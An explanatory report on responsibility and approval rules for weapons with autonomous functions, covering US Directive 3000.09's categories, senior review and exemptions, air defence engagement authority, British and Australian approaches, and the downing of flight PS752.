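# Authorization levels, operator training and rules of engagement for weapons with autonomous functions

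## Who is responsible for what when a weapon can select its own targets

Some weapons can pick out a target and fire at it without anyone ordering that particular shot. Warship guns and air defence missile batteries have had automatic modes for decades, because an incoming missile may leave the crew only seconds to react. The Israeli Harpy, a drone that searches for radar transmitters and dives on them, dates from the early 1990s. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, an article on the US law and policy site Just Security, mentions a more recent example, the V2U, a Russian drone that reportedly uses AI to find and attack targets with no operator involved. Armed forces that field such weapons say people remain responsible for what the weapons do.

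Much of the vocabulary for discussing that claim comes from the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. In June 2026 President Trump ordered an update to the directive within 90 days, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). No updated version appears to be public as of early December 2026, so the 2023 wording is still the one to work from.

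### Duty, authority and answerability

In this field, "responsible" can mean having a duty, having authority or being answerable, and these often fall to different people. A duty is a task someone must perform, such as loading the right identification codes before a patrol. Authority is the power to decide, for instance to order fire. Being answerable means having to explain the result afterwards and take the consequences, which can range from a reprimand to a trial. The technician who loads the codes has a duty but no power to fire, while a general who signs the rules for a whole theatre has authority over thousands of engagements and may never have to answer for any of them.

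Official texts do not keep these meanings separate. The directive's long chapter headed "Responsibilities" consists almost entirely of duties and approval powers: who tests the weapon, who writes the training and who signs. It repeats a department principle that personnel remain responsible for the development, deployment and use of AI, but does not name who answers to whom for a wrong shot. The White House memorandum does hold commanders "responsible and accountable", but the obligations in that clause concern free speech, surveillance and civil liberties, not a missile that hits the wrong aircraft. Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns against these weapons, called the directive an inadequate response to concerns about accountability, among others. That is a fair reading of the text, although a directive about design and approval could not take the place of military justice.

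### Autonomous, operator-supervised and semi-autonomous weapons

The US categories depend on who selects the target, regardless of how sophisticated the software is. In public debate, people more often speak of a human "in", "on" or "out of" the loop, meaning the cycle of finding, choosing and attacking a target. The directive never uses those phrases, but the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, matches them to the directive's categories roughly as follows.

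| Category | Who selects the target | What the operator can do after activation | Loop label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | The operator | Varies; with some missiles, nothing | In the loop |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | The weapon | Halt an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs | On the loop |
| Autonomous, unsupervised | The weapon | Possibly nothing | Out of the loop |

The directive's glossary defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once switched on, can choose and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator". This includes operator-supervised weapons, which can also fire without further input, although a supervisor can stop them.

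A semi-autonomous weapon has a human "in the loop" because a person chooses its target, but that person may not be able to control it until impact. A fire-and-forget missile, which homes on its target by itself after launch, counts as semi-autonomous. So does a munition that finds its target only after launch, as long as the crew's procedures make it likely that only the chosen target will be in view when the seeker switches on. A supervised autonomous weapon can therefore offer more chance to prevent a mistake than a semi-autonomous one.

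An operator of a semi-autonomous weapon may also choose a "specific target group," such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, instead of a single target. A weapon sent to attack any tank of a certain model would be autonomous, because a model of tank is not a specific target group.

Policy can move a weapon from one category to another without changing its hardware. Just Security cites the Altius, an armed drone from the US company Anduril. The company has marketed it as having an operator on the loop, and the aircraft can reportedly fly the whole mission alone. But according to a 2023 interview with Anduril's chief executive, an operator must approve each attack, which makes it semi-autonomous in use. Marketing is therefore weak evidence of how a military unit uses a weapon.

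Weapons in every category must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service explains that people must decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but need not control it manually. A 2018 US government paper called "appropriate" a flexible term with no fixed level. This flexibility is useful because a ship under missile attack and a patrol in a town need different levels of human judgment, but it also leaves no measurable threshold for failing the standard.

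### Identifying friends, and hitting the wrong target

Most of the public cases involve aircraft, which crews usually see only as a mark on a screen, called a track. To check whether a track is friendly, a battery or ship can use a radio system called identification friend or foe (IFF). It transmits a coded query, and a transponder aboard the aircraft sends back a coded reply. A valid reply marks the aircraft as a friend, but a missing reply does not establish that it is hostile. The transponder may be broken, switched off or loaded with yesterday's code. The aircraft may also be a civilian airliner, whose transponder cannot give the encrypted military reply.

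Misidentification can lead to an unintended engagement, which is a use of force that damages people or objects the operators did not intend to target. The Department of Defense includes in the term civilian harm beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. If a crew deliberately fires at a track it mistakes for an attacking fighter and destroys an airliner, that is an unintended engagement on any sensible reading, even if all the equipment worked, because the crew did not mean to hit an airliner.

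The directive lists human error and poor interaction between operator and machine as causes of failure, along with software faults, jamming and decoys. It also states that minimizing failure means reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still carrying out the mission, but it gives no figure for that level. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026), in a letter about the coming update to the directive, asked how it would prevent friendly fire by both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons.

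### One imaginary weapon, from design to firing

One example is a launcher that guards an airfield against drones and cruise missiles. It has a radar, a computer, a rack of interceptor missiles and a switch for manual or automatic engagement.

Engineers decide which combinations of speed, height and heading the software will treat as a cruise missile. They also decide whether the console has a stop control and how long after launch it works. An approving official accepts those choices before development and again before the weapon enters service. For some autonomous weapons, US policy reserves both approvals for a few very senior officials. The armed service then certifies that the crew has been trained. All of these steps take place months or years before the weapon is fired.

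Once the launcher is in the field, a commander sets rules for where the crew may fire, what it may fire at, and how sure it must be of a track's identity. US combatant commanders, who run operations in a region, must also keep the weapon within the uses officials approved. The rules may be days or weeks old when an attack comes.

Then a warning arrives that forty drones are on the way. The officer in charge, who holds what can be called mode authority, switches the weapon to automatic because the crew cannot work through forty tracks one at a time. Some minutes later, the radar picks up a friendly helicopter returning with a dead transponder, and the software classifies it as a cruise missile.

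In manual mode, the operator would have had to select that track and press a button, so the last human decision would have come perhaps a second before launch. In automatic mode, the last decision to use force came when someone turned the switch. The operator could still have pressed stop, but an operator who never noticed the track made no decision about it. The rule that classified a helicopter as a missile had been in the software since an engineer wrote it.

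With other weapons, the interval can be even longer. Someone can arm a sensor-triggered weapon and leave it to wait for months, as navies have long done with mines (which the directive excludes). Just Security describes an intermediate case, in which a brigade sends a drone swarm against a formation of tanks seen 20 minutes earlier. The tanks scatter before the swarm arrives, so the group that a person chose as the target no longer exists in that form. According to the article, it is unclear whether the drones may then hunt the tanks one by one, and how anyone could hold the approving commander responsible if they did so unlawfully.

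### Four conditions for holding someone responsible

The mechanisms for human responsibility rest on an argument that official documents seldom spell out. Blaming people for an outcome they could not have changed is unfair. To change the outcome of an engagement, a person needs:

- authority to order fire, withhold it, change the mode or call off the attack;
- knowledge of what the weapon is about to do, what it is aiming at and how it tends to go wrong;
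- time to take that in and act on it;
- a means of intervening that works, such as a stop control that still reaches the missile.

If any of these conditions is missing, the person has an excuse that most people would accept. The conditions must also be met together in the time available. Suppose an interceptor flies for eight seconds, the operator needs five to notice a mistake and decide, and the stop command takes four to work. The operator has the authority, the knowledge and a working button, but the command still takes effect one second too late.

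The law on commanders already contains most of these conditions. Article 86 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions makes superiors responsible for a subordinate's breach if they knew of it, or had information that should have told them, and did not take the feasible measures within their power. One objection is that command has never worked like this, because captains answer for their ships whether or not they were on the bridge. But a captain who was asleep below answers for earlier decisions about standing orders, training and who had the watch.

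An officer who switches a launcher to automatic, knowing that the operator cannot follow forty tracks, leaves the operator too little time to assess each one. The officer should then be judged on whether they had authority, knowledge, time and means when they made the switch. The same test applies to every decision in the chain, not only the last. The result can reflect badly on the institution, because one person may have the authority, another the knowledge and a third the stop control, so that nobody meets all four conditions. No individual can then fairly be blamed, though the state may still owe the victims compensation.

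In a hypothetical scenario published by The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, a commander receives a recommendation to strike from an ally's AI model at 02:47, with a confidence score of 0.94. Allied intelligence staff whom the commander has never met spent sixteen hours building the case. The commander has ninety seconds to decide, and the legal officer has thirty of those seconds to advise. The commander has the authority to approve the strike and can stop it by saying no, but doesn't know enough to judge the recommendation and can't learn enough in ninety seconds, especially if inclined to trust the machine (automation bias). *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, draws a wider conclusion from such arrangements and argues for treating the whole kill chain, from finding a target to striking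 it, as a weapon system in its own right.

Existing US rules cover the four conditions unevenly. The Department of Defense addresses knowledge by requiring training in a weapon's limits and a display that trained operators can readily understand. It addresses means by requiring clear procedures for switching functions off, and a weapon that cannot finish an engagement within the intended time and area must break off or get operator input. It barely addresses time. A supervisor must be able to step in before "unacceptable levels of damage occur", but the department's directive sets no minimum number of seconds for doing so.

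A Senate committee's draft of the 2027 defence bill would go further in some respects. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that it would require a way to intervene or terminate, fail-safe mechanisms for manual control, and records of the data and logic behind each target selection. The records matter most for accountability, because without them an inquiry may be unable to establish why the weapon fired.

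### What the public can find out

Outsiders can check these conditions against inquiry reports, court records and simulator experiments. After a serious accident, an armed force may convene a board of inquiry, which can question the crew and read the weapon's logs. The force may later release the board's report, often with parts redacted. These reports are the most detailed sources available, but the people who write them usually work for the institution under investigation. They also know the outcome, which makes warning signs look clearer to them than they were to the crew. Court records add testimony under oath, but few cases reach court. Experimenters can count both right and wrong decisions by operators using a simulated display, but no lives are at risk.

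Reports from current wars are harder to use as evidence because their claims are disputed. A 2021 UN report raised the possibility that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones had attacked retreating forces in Libya with no data link to an operator, but the manufacturer disputes that they acted autonomously. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told journalists that staff approved an AI system's targets in Gaza after about twenty seconds' thought, an account the Israeli military rejected. The Cove treats the figures as unsettled, which seems right.

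All of this evidence is skewed toward failures. Armed forces investigate engagements that kill the wrong people, but they have little reason to publish accounts of missiles correctly destroyed or airliners that an operator recognized in time. The public record therefore lacks the total number of engagements needed to calculate an error rate. Two wrongful shootdowns would be an error rate of 10 percent in 20 automatic engagements and 0.1 percent in 2,000, yet the published reports could be identical. Accident reports can establish that a safeguard failed, and often how, but not how often it fails or whether crews in manual mode would have done better.

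Approvals are also hard for outsiders to see. A Pentagon spokesperson quoted in DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) would not discuss the review of any particular weapon. Congress has since required annual reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons through 2029, according to the Congressional Research Service, but these go to the defence committees. The Senate draft would also create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The public record lacks information on near misses, and the repository would not fill that gap if it stayed classified.

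## Approval before a weapon is developed and fielded

In the United States, three senior defence officials must approve certain autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before fielding. This procedure, called senior review, is in addition to the ordinary process for buying weapons. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 sets out the procedure and exempts several large groups of weapons from it.

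### Who approves, and when

The Under Secretary of Defense for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer, take part in both reviews. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering joins them before development, and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment joins them before fielding. All three officials in a review must approve the request. The armed service or agency that wants the weapon submits the request, and a working group with staff from the policy, acquisition, research, testing, AI and legal offices and the Joint Staff helps the officials examine it.

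Laboratory work and early prototypes can go ahead without senior review because they come before formal development. In a major programme, formal development begins at "Milestone B", when the department commits to engineering a product. In other programmes, it begins after the preliminary design review, once engineers have a basic design and have reduced the main technical risks.

Fielding means making a weapon available for operational use, as opposed to tests, exercises or experiments. The definition includes prototypes, so a service cannot avoid the fielding review by calling a weapon a prototype. The directive requires both reviews for a weapon that the department will develop and then field, which suggests that a weapon bought ready-made would need only the fielding review.

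### What the officials must verify

The first review deals mainly with designs and plans, and the second with what the developers have built and tested.

| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design lets commanders and operators exercise appropriate judgment | Demonstrations show that the controls, doctrine and training allow it |
| Time and area | The weapon is designed to finish within the intended limits, or else stop or ask the operator | No separate item |
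| Risk to non-targets | The design and the plan for using the weapon account for it | No separate item |
| Failure and tampering | The design minimizes the likelihood and consequences of failure | Protections are in place, along with monitoring for changes in environment, data and use |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests, including enemy countermeasures | Tests have assessed performance and shown that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly |
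| Training and display | No separate item | Training is adequate and in use; trained operators can readily understand the display and switch functions off |
| AI principles | Plans exist for meeting the department's ethical principles | Use of the AI will be consistent with those principles |
| Law | Preliminary legal review complete | Legal review complete |

The limits on time and area apply to every weapon the directive covers, but officials need not verify them as a separate item before fielding. The directive also doesn't set a pass mark, such as a maximum rate of wrong targets. It makes the research under secretary responsible for overseeing "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability", so the department may have figures elsewhere. Without such figures, two sets of officials could reach different decisions from the same test results while both following the rules.

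A survey by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, gives some reason to doubt that AI projects are ready for these checks. According to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), the GAO questioned officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Three did not know whether anyone would monitor their project after deployment, and four said their project's requirements did not align with the department's responsible-AI tenets. The ten included surveillance and decision tools as well as weapons, and some were at an early stage, so the survey does not show that any weapon passed senior review with these defects. The staffing shortage is more worrying, because the division that helps teach the guidelines had filled only three of its ten authorized posts by February 2026.

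### The four exemptions

The following weapons do not need senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons that have no mode in which they are meant to work autonomously;
- operator-supervised autonomous weapons that defend occupied bases, or crewed ships, aircraft and vehicles, against attacks that come very fast or in large numbers;
- operator-supervised autonomous weapons that defend deployed drones and other uncrewed craft;
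- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, as a radio jammer does.

Every exemption except the one for semi-autonomous weapons requires the targets to be "materiel", meaning equipment and not people. An exempt weapon still goes through testing, legal review and the normal acquisition process, and the service still has to certify its operators. The department's acquisition rules are supposed to require a written record of why the weapon is exempt, once before development and again before fielding.

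### Three weapons put through the rules

A Patriot battery defending an occupied air base against a missile raid falls under the exemption for local defence. Patriot is a US air defence system that fires interceptor missiles at aircraft and missiles. In its automatic mode it can select and engage targets while an operator watches, which makes it an operator-supervised autonomous weapon. Because the system has this mode, the exemption for semi-autonomous weapons would not apply even if the crew chose every target by hand.

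The limit to materiel gives less protection than it seems to, because an aircraft counts as equipment even when it has a crew. The exemption therefore covers an automatic mode that can kill a pilot. However, using that mode to attack aircraft far from anything the battery was defending would not be local defence, and would need specific approval from the senior officials.

A loitering munition is an expendable armed drone that can wait over an area before it dives on a target. If an operator selects a vehicle on the video feed, and the drone then locks on and steers itself into it, the weapon is semi-autonomous because a person chose the target. It needs no senior review, provided it has no autonomous mode.

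If the operator instead tells the same munition to search an area and attack any vehicle of a certain type, the munition selects the target, so it counts as autonomous. No exemption applies, because it is attacking rather than defending a base or a craft, and its warhead is lethal. It therefore needs both senior reviews. They are required even if an operator watches the video and can call off the dive, because supervised weapons are exempt only when they are defensive.

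If the munition offers both modes, the whole system needs senior review, even if units expect to use the search mode rarely. If a software update adds that mode to a drone already in service, the directive treats the drone as a modified non-autonomous weapon, which requires review even if its exterior is unchanged.

These classifications depend heavily on what the service says it intends. The test for exempting a semi-autonomous weapon is whether it has a mode *intended* to be autonomous, so a drone whose software could choose targets may stay outside senior review if its approved procedures leave the choice to a person. The service that wants the weapon also classifies it first, and the working group can advise on whether it needs review only if the service or agency asks. Doubtful cases can probably escape review most easily at this stage, because senior officials cannot veto a weapon that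 is not sent to them.

### Modified weapons and urgent waivers

A new version of an approved weapon needs both reviews again if substantial differences in its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures take it outside the earlier approval. For example, suppose officials had approved a munition to find and attack missile launchers in open desert. Retraining it to attack supply trucks would change its targets and using it in a city would change its operating environment, but correcting a fault in its battery display would change neither.

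Cases in between depend on the word "substantially", which the directive does not define. This matters more for weapons that use machine learning, because developers may retrain the software often. Ten updates could each look minor but together produce a weapon that behaves quite differently from the one officials approved. The directive partly addresses this by requiring further testing when software changes and monitoring for changes that call for more tests. Someone still has to notice when the combined updates have changed the weapon enough that the original approval no longer covers it.

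In cases of urgent military need, any of the four officials who take part in the senior reviews may ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive the review requirements. The directive does not specify what counts as urgent, how long a waiver lasts or whether the review must take place later. On the plain text, a waiver removes the senior approvals and their checklist but not the duties to test the weapon, train its operators and review its legality, because those duties also appear in parts of the directive that the waiver clause does not mention.

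A waiver power is reasonable in itself. If an enemy introduced a new kind of drone that existing defences could not stop, people could die while a new defence spent months in review. But urgent need tends to arise in wartime, when a weapon is most likely to go straight into combat and its makers have had the least time to learn how it fails.

### How often the department has used the review

In 2019, when the procedure was about seven years old, defence officials said that no weapon had yet needed senior review. Perhaps nobody had proposed an autonomous weapon outside the exemptions. The services may also have kept an operator involved in selecting targets partly to avoid the review, in which case the policy was influencing designs even though no weapon had gone through the review. The statement is consistent with both explanations and does not show whether the officials would ever refuse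 a weapon that a service badly wanted.

The department has said little since. In August 2023 it announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. A Pentagon spokeswoman would not tell Bajak (2023), in *Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy*, whether the department was formally assessing any fully autonomous lethal weapon. In June 2026 DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* still described the department as "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the directive. The public therefore does not know how many weapons have gone through senior review, how many passed, or whether the deputy secretary has ever granted a waiver.

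Besides the annual reports, the 2024 defence act requires the Pentagon to tell the defence committees about changes to the directive within 30 days. The 2026 act added a requirement to notify Congress of waivers. These requirements could discourage careless use of the waiver, but outside researchers will learn little from them unless the committees publish what they are told.

### Criticism of the directive, and the defence of it

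Human Rights Watch, which wants a binding international treaty, complained that the 2023 directive revised the original 2012 policy without radically changing it. The directive falls short of such a treaty because it applies only to the Department of Defense, remains in force for up to ten years, and can be replaced by the department at any time. It sets requirements that a weapon must meet but does not prohibit any particular weapon, as Breaking Defense (2023) reported.

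Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote the directive, told Breaking Defense during the revision in 2022 that the directive's "fundamental approach" remained sound and called it a very responsible way to bring autonomy into weapons. He told DefenseScoop (2023) that the new version still left out cyber weapons because other policies already governed them.

The two sides disagree about whether any autonomous weapon should be off limits regardless of its test results. Human Rights Watch believes some should be, and that no internal procedure can settle the matter. Horowitz's position makes sense if officials can tell which weapons are controllable and will reject the rest. The directive allows them to refuse a weapon, and its flow chart includes a box that reads "Do not develop or field the system." But there are no refusals or approvals on the public record, so the case for the procedure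 rests on its written rules.

### The rewrite ordered in 2026

Pentagon leaders have pushed for speed in 2026. A January strategy memo called for an "AI-first" fighting force. In a speech that month, quoted by NPR, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". He also announced a team that can waive non-statutory requirements. Directive 3000.09 is department policy rather than statute, but its own waiver clause allows only the deputy secretary to waive its requirements.

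President Trump's memorandum NSPM-11 followed on June 5. It orders a new version of the directive within 90 days and requires a review every year. According to CSIS, this is the directive's first fixed revision cycle; the 2012 version lasted just over a decade. Annual review could help the rules keep up with the technology, but it also gives each year's leadership a routine opportunity to loosen them.

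The memorandum does not mention senior review. In it, the White House tells agencies to eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but also to ensure that AI is reliable and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) adds that the policy will preserve clear lines of accountability under the chain of command. A new directive could keep the two reviews and still meet all of these aims, or it could treat one of the reviews as an unnecessary barrier.

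The memorandum requires agencies to make sure that no company can block, disable or materially modify an AI system that the armed forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. The stated reason is to protect troops who rely on the system. The requirement also rules out one possible safeguard, letting a manufacturer switch off a weapon that it believes a unit is misusing, and leaves government officials and commanders to stop misuse.

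In the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Horowitz, by then at a think tank, and Vinh Nguyen describe the memorandum as speeding up adoption and revoking some Biden administration restrictions. The 90 days ended on September 3, and without a public text, outsiders cannot tell what happened to the reviews, the exemptions or the waiver.

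Senator Ruben Gallego, a Marine Corps veteran, questioned the timetable a week after the memorandum appeared. In a letter to Hegseth, Gallego (2026) warned that an adversary could manipulate a hastily fielded weapon into killing allied soldiers or local civilians. The host country might then restrict US bases or overflights, which would hurt the United States more than losing the weapon. Gallego asked whether the department had studied this risk, whether it briefed allies about autonomous weapons on their territory, and whether its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group had staff assigned to civilian harm. He requested answers to the letter's six questions by June 26.

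The argument is speculative, as Gallego cites no such incident. But a rushed process would probably lose testing against enemy interference first. Both senior reviews deal with such interference, and testing a weapon against an opponent who is actively trying to fool it takes time.

Faster buying does not necessarily weaken senior review. Vincent (2026) reported in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that Hegseth issued a memo in November meant to shorten the lengthy approvals for counter-drone weapons. Many of those weapons would be exempt from senior review anyway if they protect bases or ships and an operator supervises them.

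Congress could write safeguards into law so that the department could not change them on its own. Senators have proposed separate bills, including S. 4697 from Adam Schiff and one from Chris Coons and Jack Reed. The annual defence authorization act is the more likely route, because Congress passes one every year. According to Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026), the House committee approved its version late on June 4. Trump signed the memorandum the next day. The safeguards that the Arms Control Association reported are in the Senate committee's draft.

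*Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) describes a year of public disagreement between Congress and the Pentagon, which helps explain why lawmakers might not leave the subject to a directive. A committee draft is not binding until both chambers pass the same text and it becomes law. If the Senate's provisions became law, a deputy secretary could waive them only if the law allowed it.

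### Legal review of new weapons

Senior review includes a legal review, which many countries have a treaty duty to carry out. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". Britain and Australia are parties to the protocol. The United States is not, but Pentagon policy requires legal reviews of both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. The munition that locks on to an operator's chosen vehicle therefore needs a legal review, even though it does not need senior review.

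Reviewers usually first ask whether a treaty bans the weapon outright, as treaties ban biological weapons and blinding lasers. They then ask whether it causes unnecessary suffering by its nature, and whether a force can aim it at a military target and limit its effects. They judge the weapon by its normal or expected use, since almost any weapon can be misused. They can also approve a weapon with conditions. Lawyers might accept the vehicle-hunting munition for use against armoured columns in open country but rule it out wherever similarly shaped civilian vehicles are on the roads.

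Autonomy makes legal review harder. A reviewer can assess a rifle and leave the choice of target to the soldier, but the vehicle-hunting munition's software makes part of that choice. The reviewer therefore needs to know how often the software mistakes a bus for an armoured carrier, and in what light and weather. Answering that takes engineers as much as lawyers, and the answer can change with the next software update. The Pentagon therefore also requires legal reviews of modifications.

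Article 36 does not oblige states to publish their reviews, and no international body checks them. Only a minority of states are known to have a formal review procedure. A legal review cannot approve a particular attack in advance. Commanders and the lawyers who advise them make that judgment during operations.

### Britain and Australia

Britain's Ministry of Defence published *JSP 936*, a policy on dependable AI, in November 2024. The policy applies to AI across defence, whether or not it is in a weapon, and the approval a project needs depends on how serious its ethical risks are. Each major defence organization appoints a senior officer for responsible AI, who oversees how its projects assess and manage those risks. The organization can approve lower-risk projects itself, while those with the most serious risks can go as far as ministers for approval.

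The two systems therefore cover different technologies. Software that recommends targets to a headquarters is not a weapon, so it falls outside Directive 3000.09, but in Britain it needs an ethical risk assessment. An older automatic gun that follows fixed rules about speed and heading may not count as AI, yet it is an autonomous weapon under the US definitions. The British approach adjusts better to the stakes, since dangerous uses of AI get more scrutiny than harmless ones. But it depends on people who want their project to succeed rating its risk honestly, much as the American approach depends on an honest statement of intended use.

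In a 2019 paper for the UN talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva, *Australia's System of Control and applications for Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Australia described a series of controls that apply to weapons in general, rather than a special approval for autonomous ones. They begin with the law and the weapon's design, continue through testing, Article 36 review and the training of personnel, and extend to rules of engagement, targeting procedures and evaluation after use. Australia argues that these controls together provide human control, so it need not depend on a person acting at the last moment.

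This is a realistic account of how armed forces work, and it covers weapons that would be exempt under the US procedure. Its weakness is that responsibility can be divided so that no one deals with a known fault. A designer may count on training to deal with it, while the trainers assume that the rules of engagement will keep the weapon out of situations where the fault matters. The US procedure at least requires three named officials to consider the whole weapon at one time. Under either system, acceptance into service only allows units to have the weapon, and someone in the field must still have the authority to order it to fire.

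## Authority to order an air defence engagement

Air defence forces decide before an attack who may order fire. Engagement authority is the power to order fire at a target, which a named commander holds or delegates. Identification authority is the power to declare a track friendly, hostile or unknown. The two often belong to different people, who are sometimes far apart.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Countering Air and Missile Threats* (2017) gives a detailed public account of how US forces divide the authority to order air defence engagements. The U.S. Air Force's *Summary of Key Changes for AFDP 3-01, Counterair Operations* mentions a newer edition from April 2023, so some details may have changed.

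### Why identification and firing are separate decisions

Suppose an unknown track is heading for a port. An operations centre compares it with flight plans, IFF replies and other radars, and declares it hostile. An officer with a third power, commit authority, then tells a missile battery to track and target it, or sends up a fighter. Commit authority covers only preparation, so the battery still needs an order to fire from the holder of engagement authority. Even where one headquarters holds both commit and engagement authority, US doctrine treats the order to fire as a separate decision.

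Authority is split partly because an operations centre can draw on many sensors and the civil flight schedule, while a battery may see little more than a mark on its own radar. There is also a political reason. A theatre commander may let junior officers prepare an engagement but reserve the order to fire, so that they do not widen a war by accident. The split slows engagements and makes them depend on a working link between the battery and higher command.

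The officer who orders fire also relies on someone else's identification of the target. An aircraft may be labelled "hostile" on strong evidence, such as a pilot's sighting or a known launch point, or merely because it strayed from its approved route and nothing else identified it. Some systems, including Patriot and the Aegis system on US warships, can assign the label automatically. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, automatic labelling saves time in a crowded sky but can lead to fire on friendly or civilian aircraft, or protect an enemy.

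### From the theatre commander to a battery or ship

The joint force commander holds engagement authority within a theatre and normally delegates it to an area air defence commander, usually the officer whose service supplies most of the air and missile defences. The area commander can delegate it to regional and sector commanders, who can pass it to a battalion's fire direction centre or a single firing unit. At sea, the regional or sector commander may be aboard a ship.

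How far down the chain of command the authority to fire is delegated depends on the target. In an example from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, short-range units may decide to fire at drones and cruise missiles, and missile batteries may decide to fire at ballistic missiles. For enemy aircraft, the decision normally stays with the sector commander or higher. A ballistic missile leaves little time to decide and has nobody on board, whereas an aircraft could turn out to be friendly or an airliner.

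Under centralized control, a battery must ask higher headquarters about every track before engaging. Under decentralized control, the higher headquarters watches and intervenes only when it sees a problem, such as two batteries firing at one target or a battery about to hit a friendly aircraft. This is supervisory control of people instead of machines, and it also needs a supervisor who notices problems in time and a working communications link.

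Some authority has moved to local commanders because of small drones. Under the U.S. Air Force's *Point Defense of Air Bases*, an air base commander who has been delegated the authority can defend the base with its own weapons, either independently or under the area commander.

NATO runs a comparable chain of command from its air command at Ramstein in Germany through regional air operations centres, but member governments keep some decisions, notably whether to shoot down a hijacked airliner. Croatia states in a reservation to *AJP-3.3*, NATO's air operations doctrine, that its command network and ground-based air defences do not follow the NATO structure. Neighbouring batteries in a coalition may therefore have different chains of command and follow different rules.

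### Weapons hold, tight and free

Delegation settles who may decide. A standing order called the weapons control status settles which tracks a unit may fire at.

| Status | Track identified as friendly | Track unknown | Track identified as hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons hold | No | Only if higher authority orders it | Only if higher authority orders it |
| Weapons tight (the normal status) | No | No | Yes |
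| Weapons free | No | Yes | Yes |

A battery under centralized control at weapons tight must still ask permission before firing at a hostile track, because the weapons control status does not replace authorization from the chain of command.

At weapons tight, the protection of aircraft depends mostly on correct identification, because misidentifying a protected aircraft as hostile makes it a permitted target. At weapons free, an unidentified airliner is a permitted target even if no one has made such an error, which is why commanders may confine the status to a small zone, for example around key government buildings.

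Commanders can set one weapons control status for aircraft and another for ballistic missiles, and can vary the status by area and weapon. US forces generally announce changes by voice and text chat, not over the data link that carries the radar picture. A crew that misses a message could therefore apply the wrong status even when its radar picture is accurate.

A unit under attack, or under threat of one, may defend itself under all three weapons control statuses, even weapons hold (the limits of that right belong with rules of engagement). A crew that wrongly believes a track is a missile coming at them therefore has permission to fire under any status.

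On the order "cease engagement", the crew stops the firing sequence against a target but lets missiles already in the air continue. "Hold fire" is the emergency order, and it requires the crew to stop missiles in flight as well, if the equipment can do so.

### When a unit loses contact with headquarters

US doctrine calls a unit "autonomous" when it has lost voice, data link and chat contact with its headquarters. The term does not refer to autonomous weapons. An autonomous unit's commander takes full responsibility for firing but must still follow the existing rules of engagement, weapons control status and earlier directives. A battery that was at weapons tight when it lost contact stays at weapons tight.

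Iran had the opposite rule for at least some of its launchers in January 2020. According to the Civil Aviation Organization of the Islamic Republic of Iran's *PS752 Accident Investigation* (2020), an operator who could not reach the coordination centre and had no order to fire was "not authorized to fire". The rule did not prevent the shooting down of flight 752. The American rule keeps a battery useful when an enemy cuts its communications, but beside a busy international airport the Iranian rule is plainly better because it protects aircraft when the battery cannot check what it is looking at.

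### Ukraine International Airlines flight 752

At about 2 a.m. on January 8, 2020, Iran fired some 22 ballistic missiles at two bases in Iraq that housed US troops. It expected retaliation and put its air defences on the highest alert, but kept Tehran's airspace open. The Revolutionary Guards had placed a Russian-made SA-15 (Tor-M1) launcher west of the city. From about 4 a.m. the military had to approve every airliner's departure from the main international airport, to keep air defence crews from mistaking one for an enemy. Flight 752, a Boeing 737 bound for Kyiv, received that approval and took off at 6:12.

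Most of what is known about the next few minutes comes from Iran's interim report (July 2020) and final report (March 2021). The Government of Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021) sets out the final report's account and checks it against other intelligence.

The first error was in the launcher's alignment. According to Iran, the crew moved the launcher 100 metres at 4:54 and failed to realign it with north. The resulting error was 105 degrees according to the final report and 107 according to the interim report. On the interim figures, the airliner was at a bearing of 143 degrees from the launcher, roughly southeast, where the airport lies. The operator's display showed it at 250 degrees, so an airliner on a routine departure appeared to be approaching Tehran from the direction of Iraq.

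The operator detected the target at 6:13:56 and, 23 seconds later, tried to report it to the coordination centre. The message did not get through, and it does not appear in the centre's recordings. After another 20 seconds without an answer, the operator fired. A second missile followed 30 seconds after the first. The aircraft crashed at 6:18, killing all 176 people on board.

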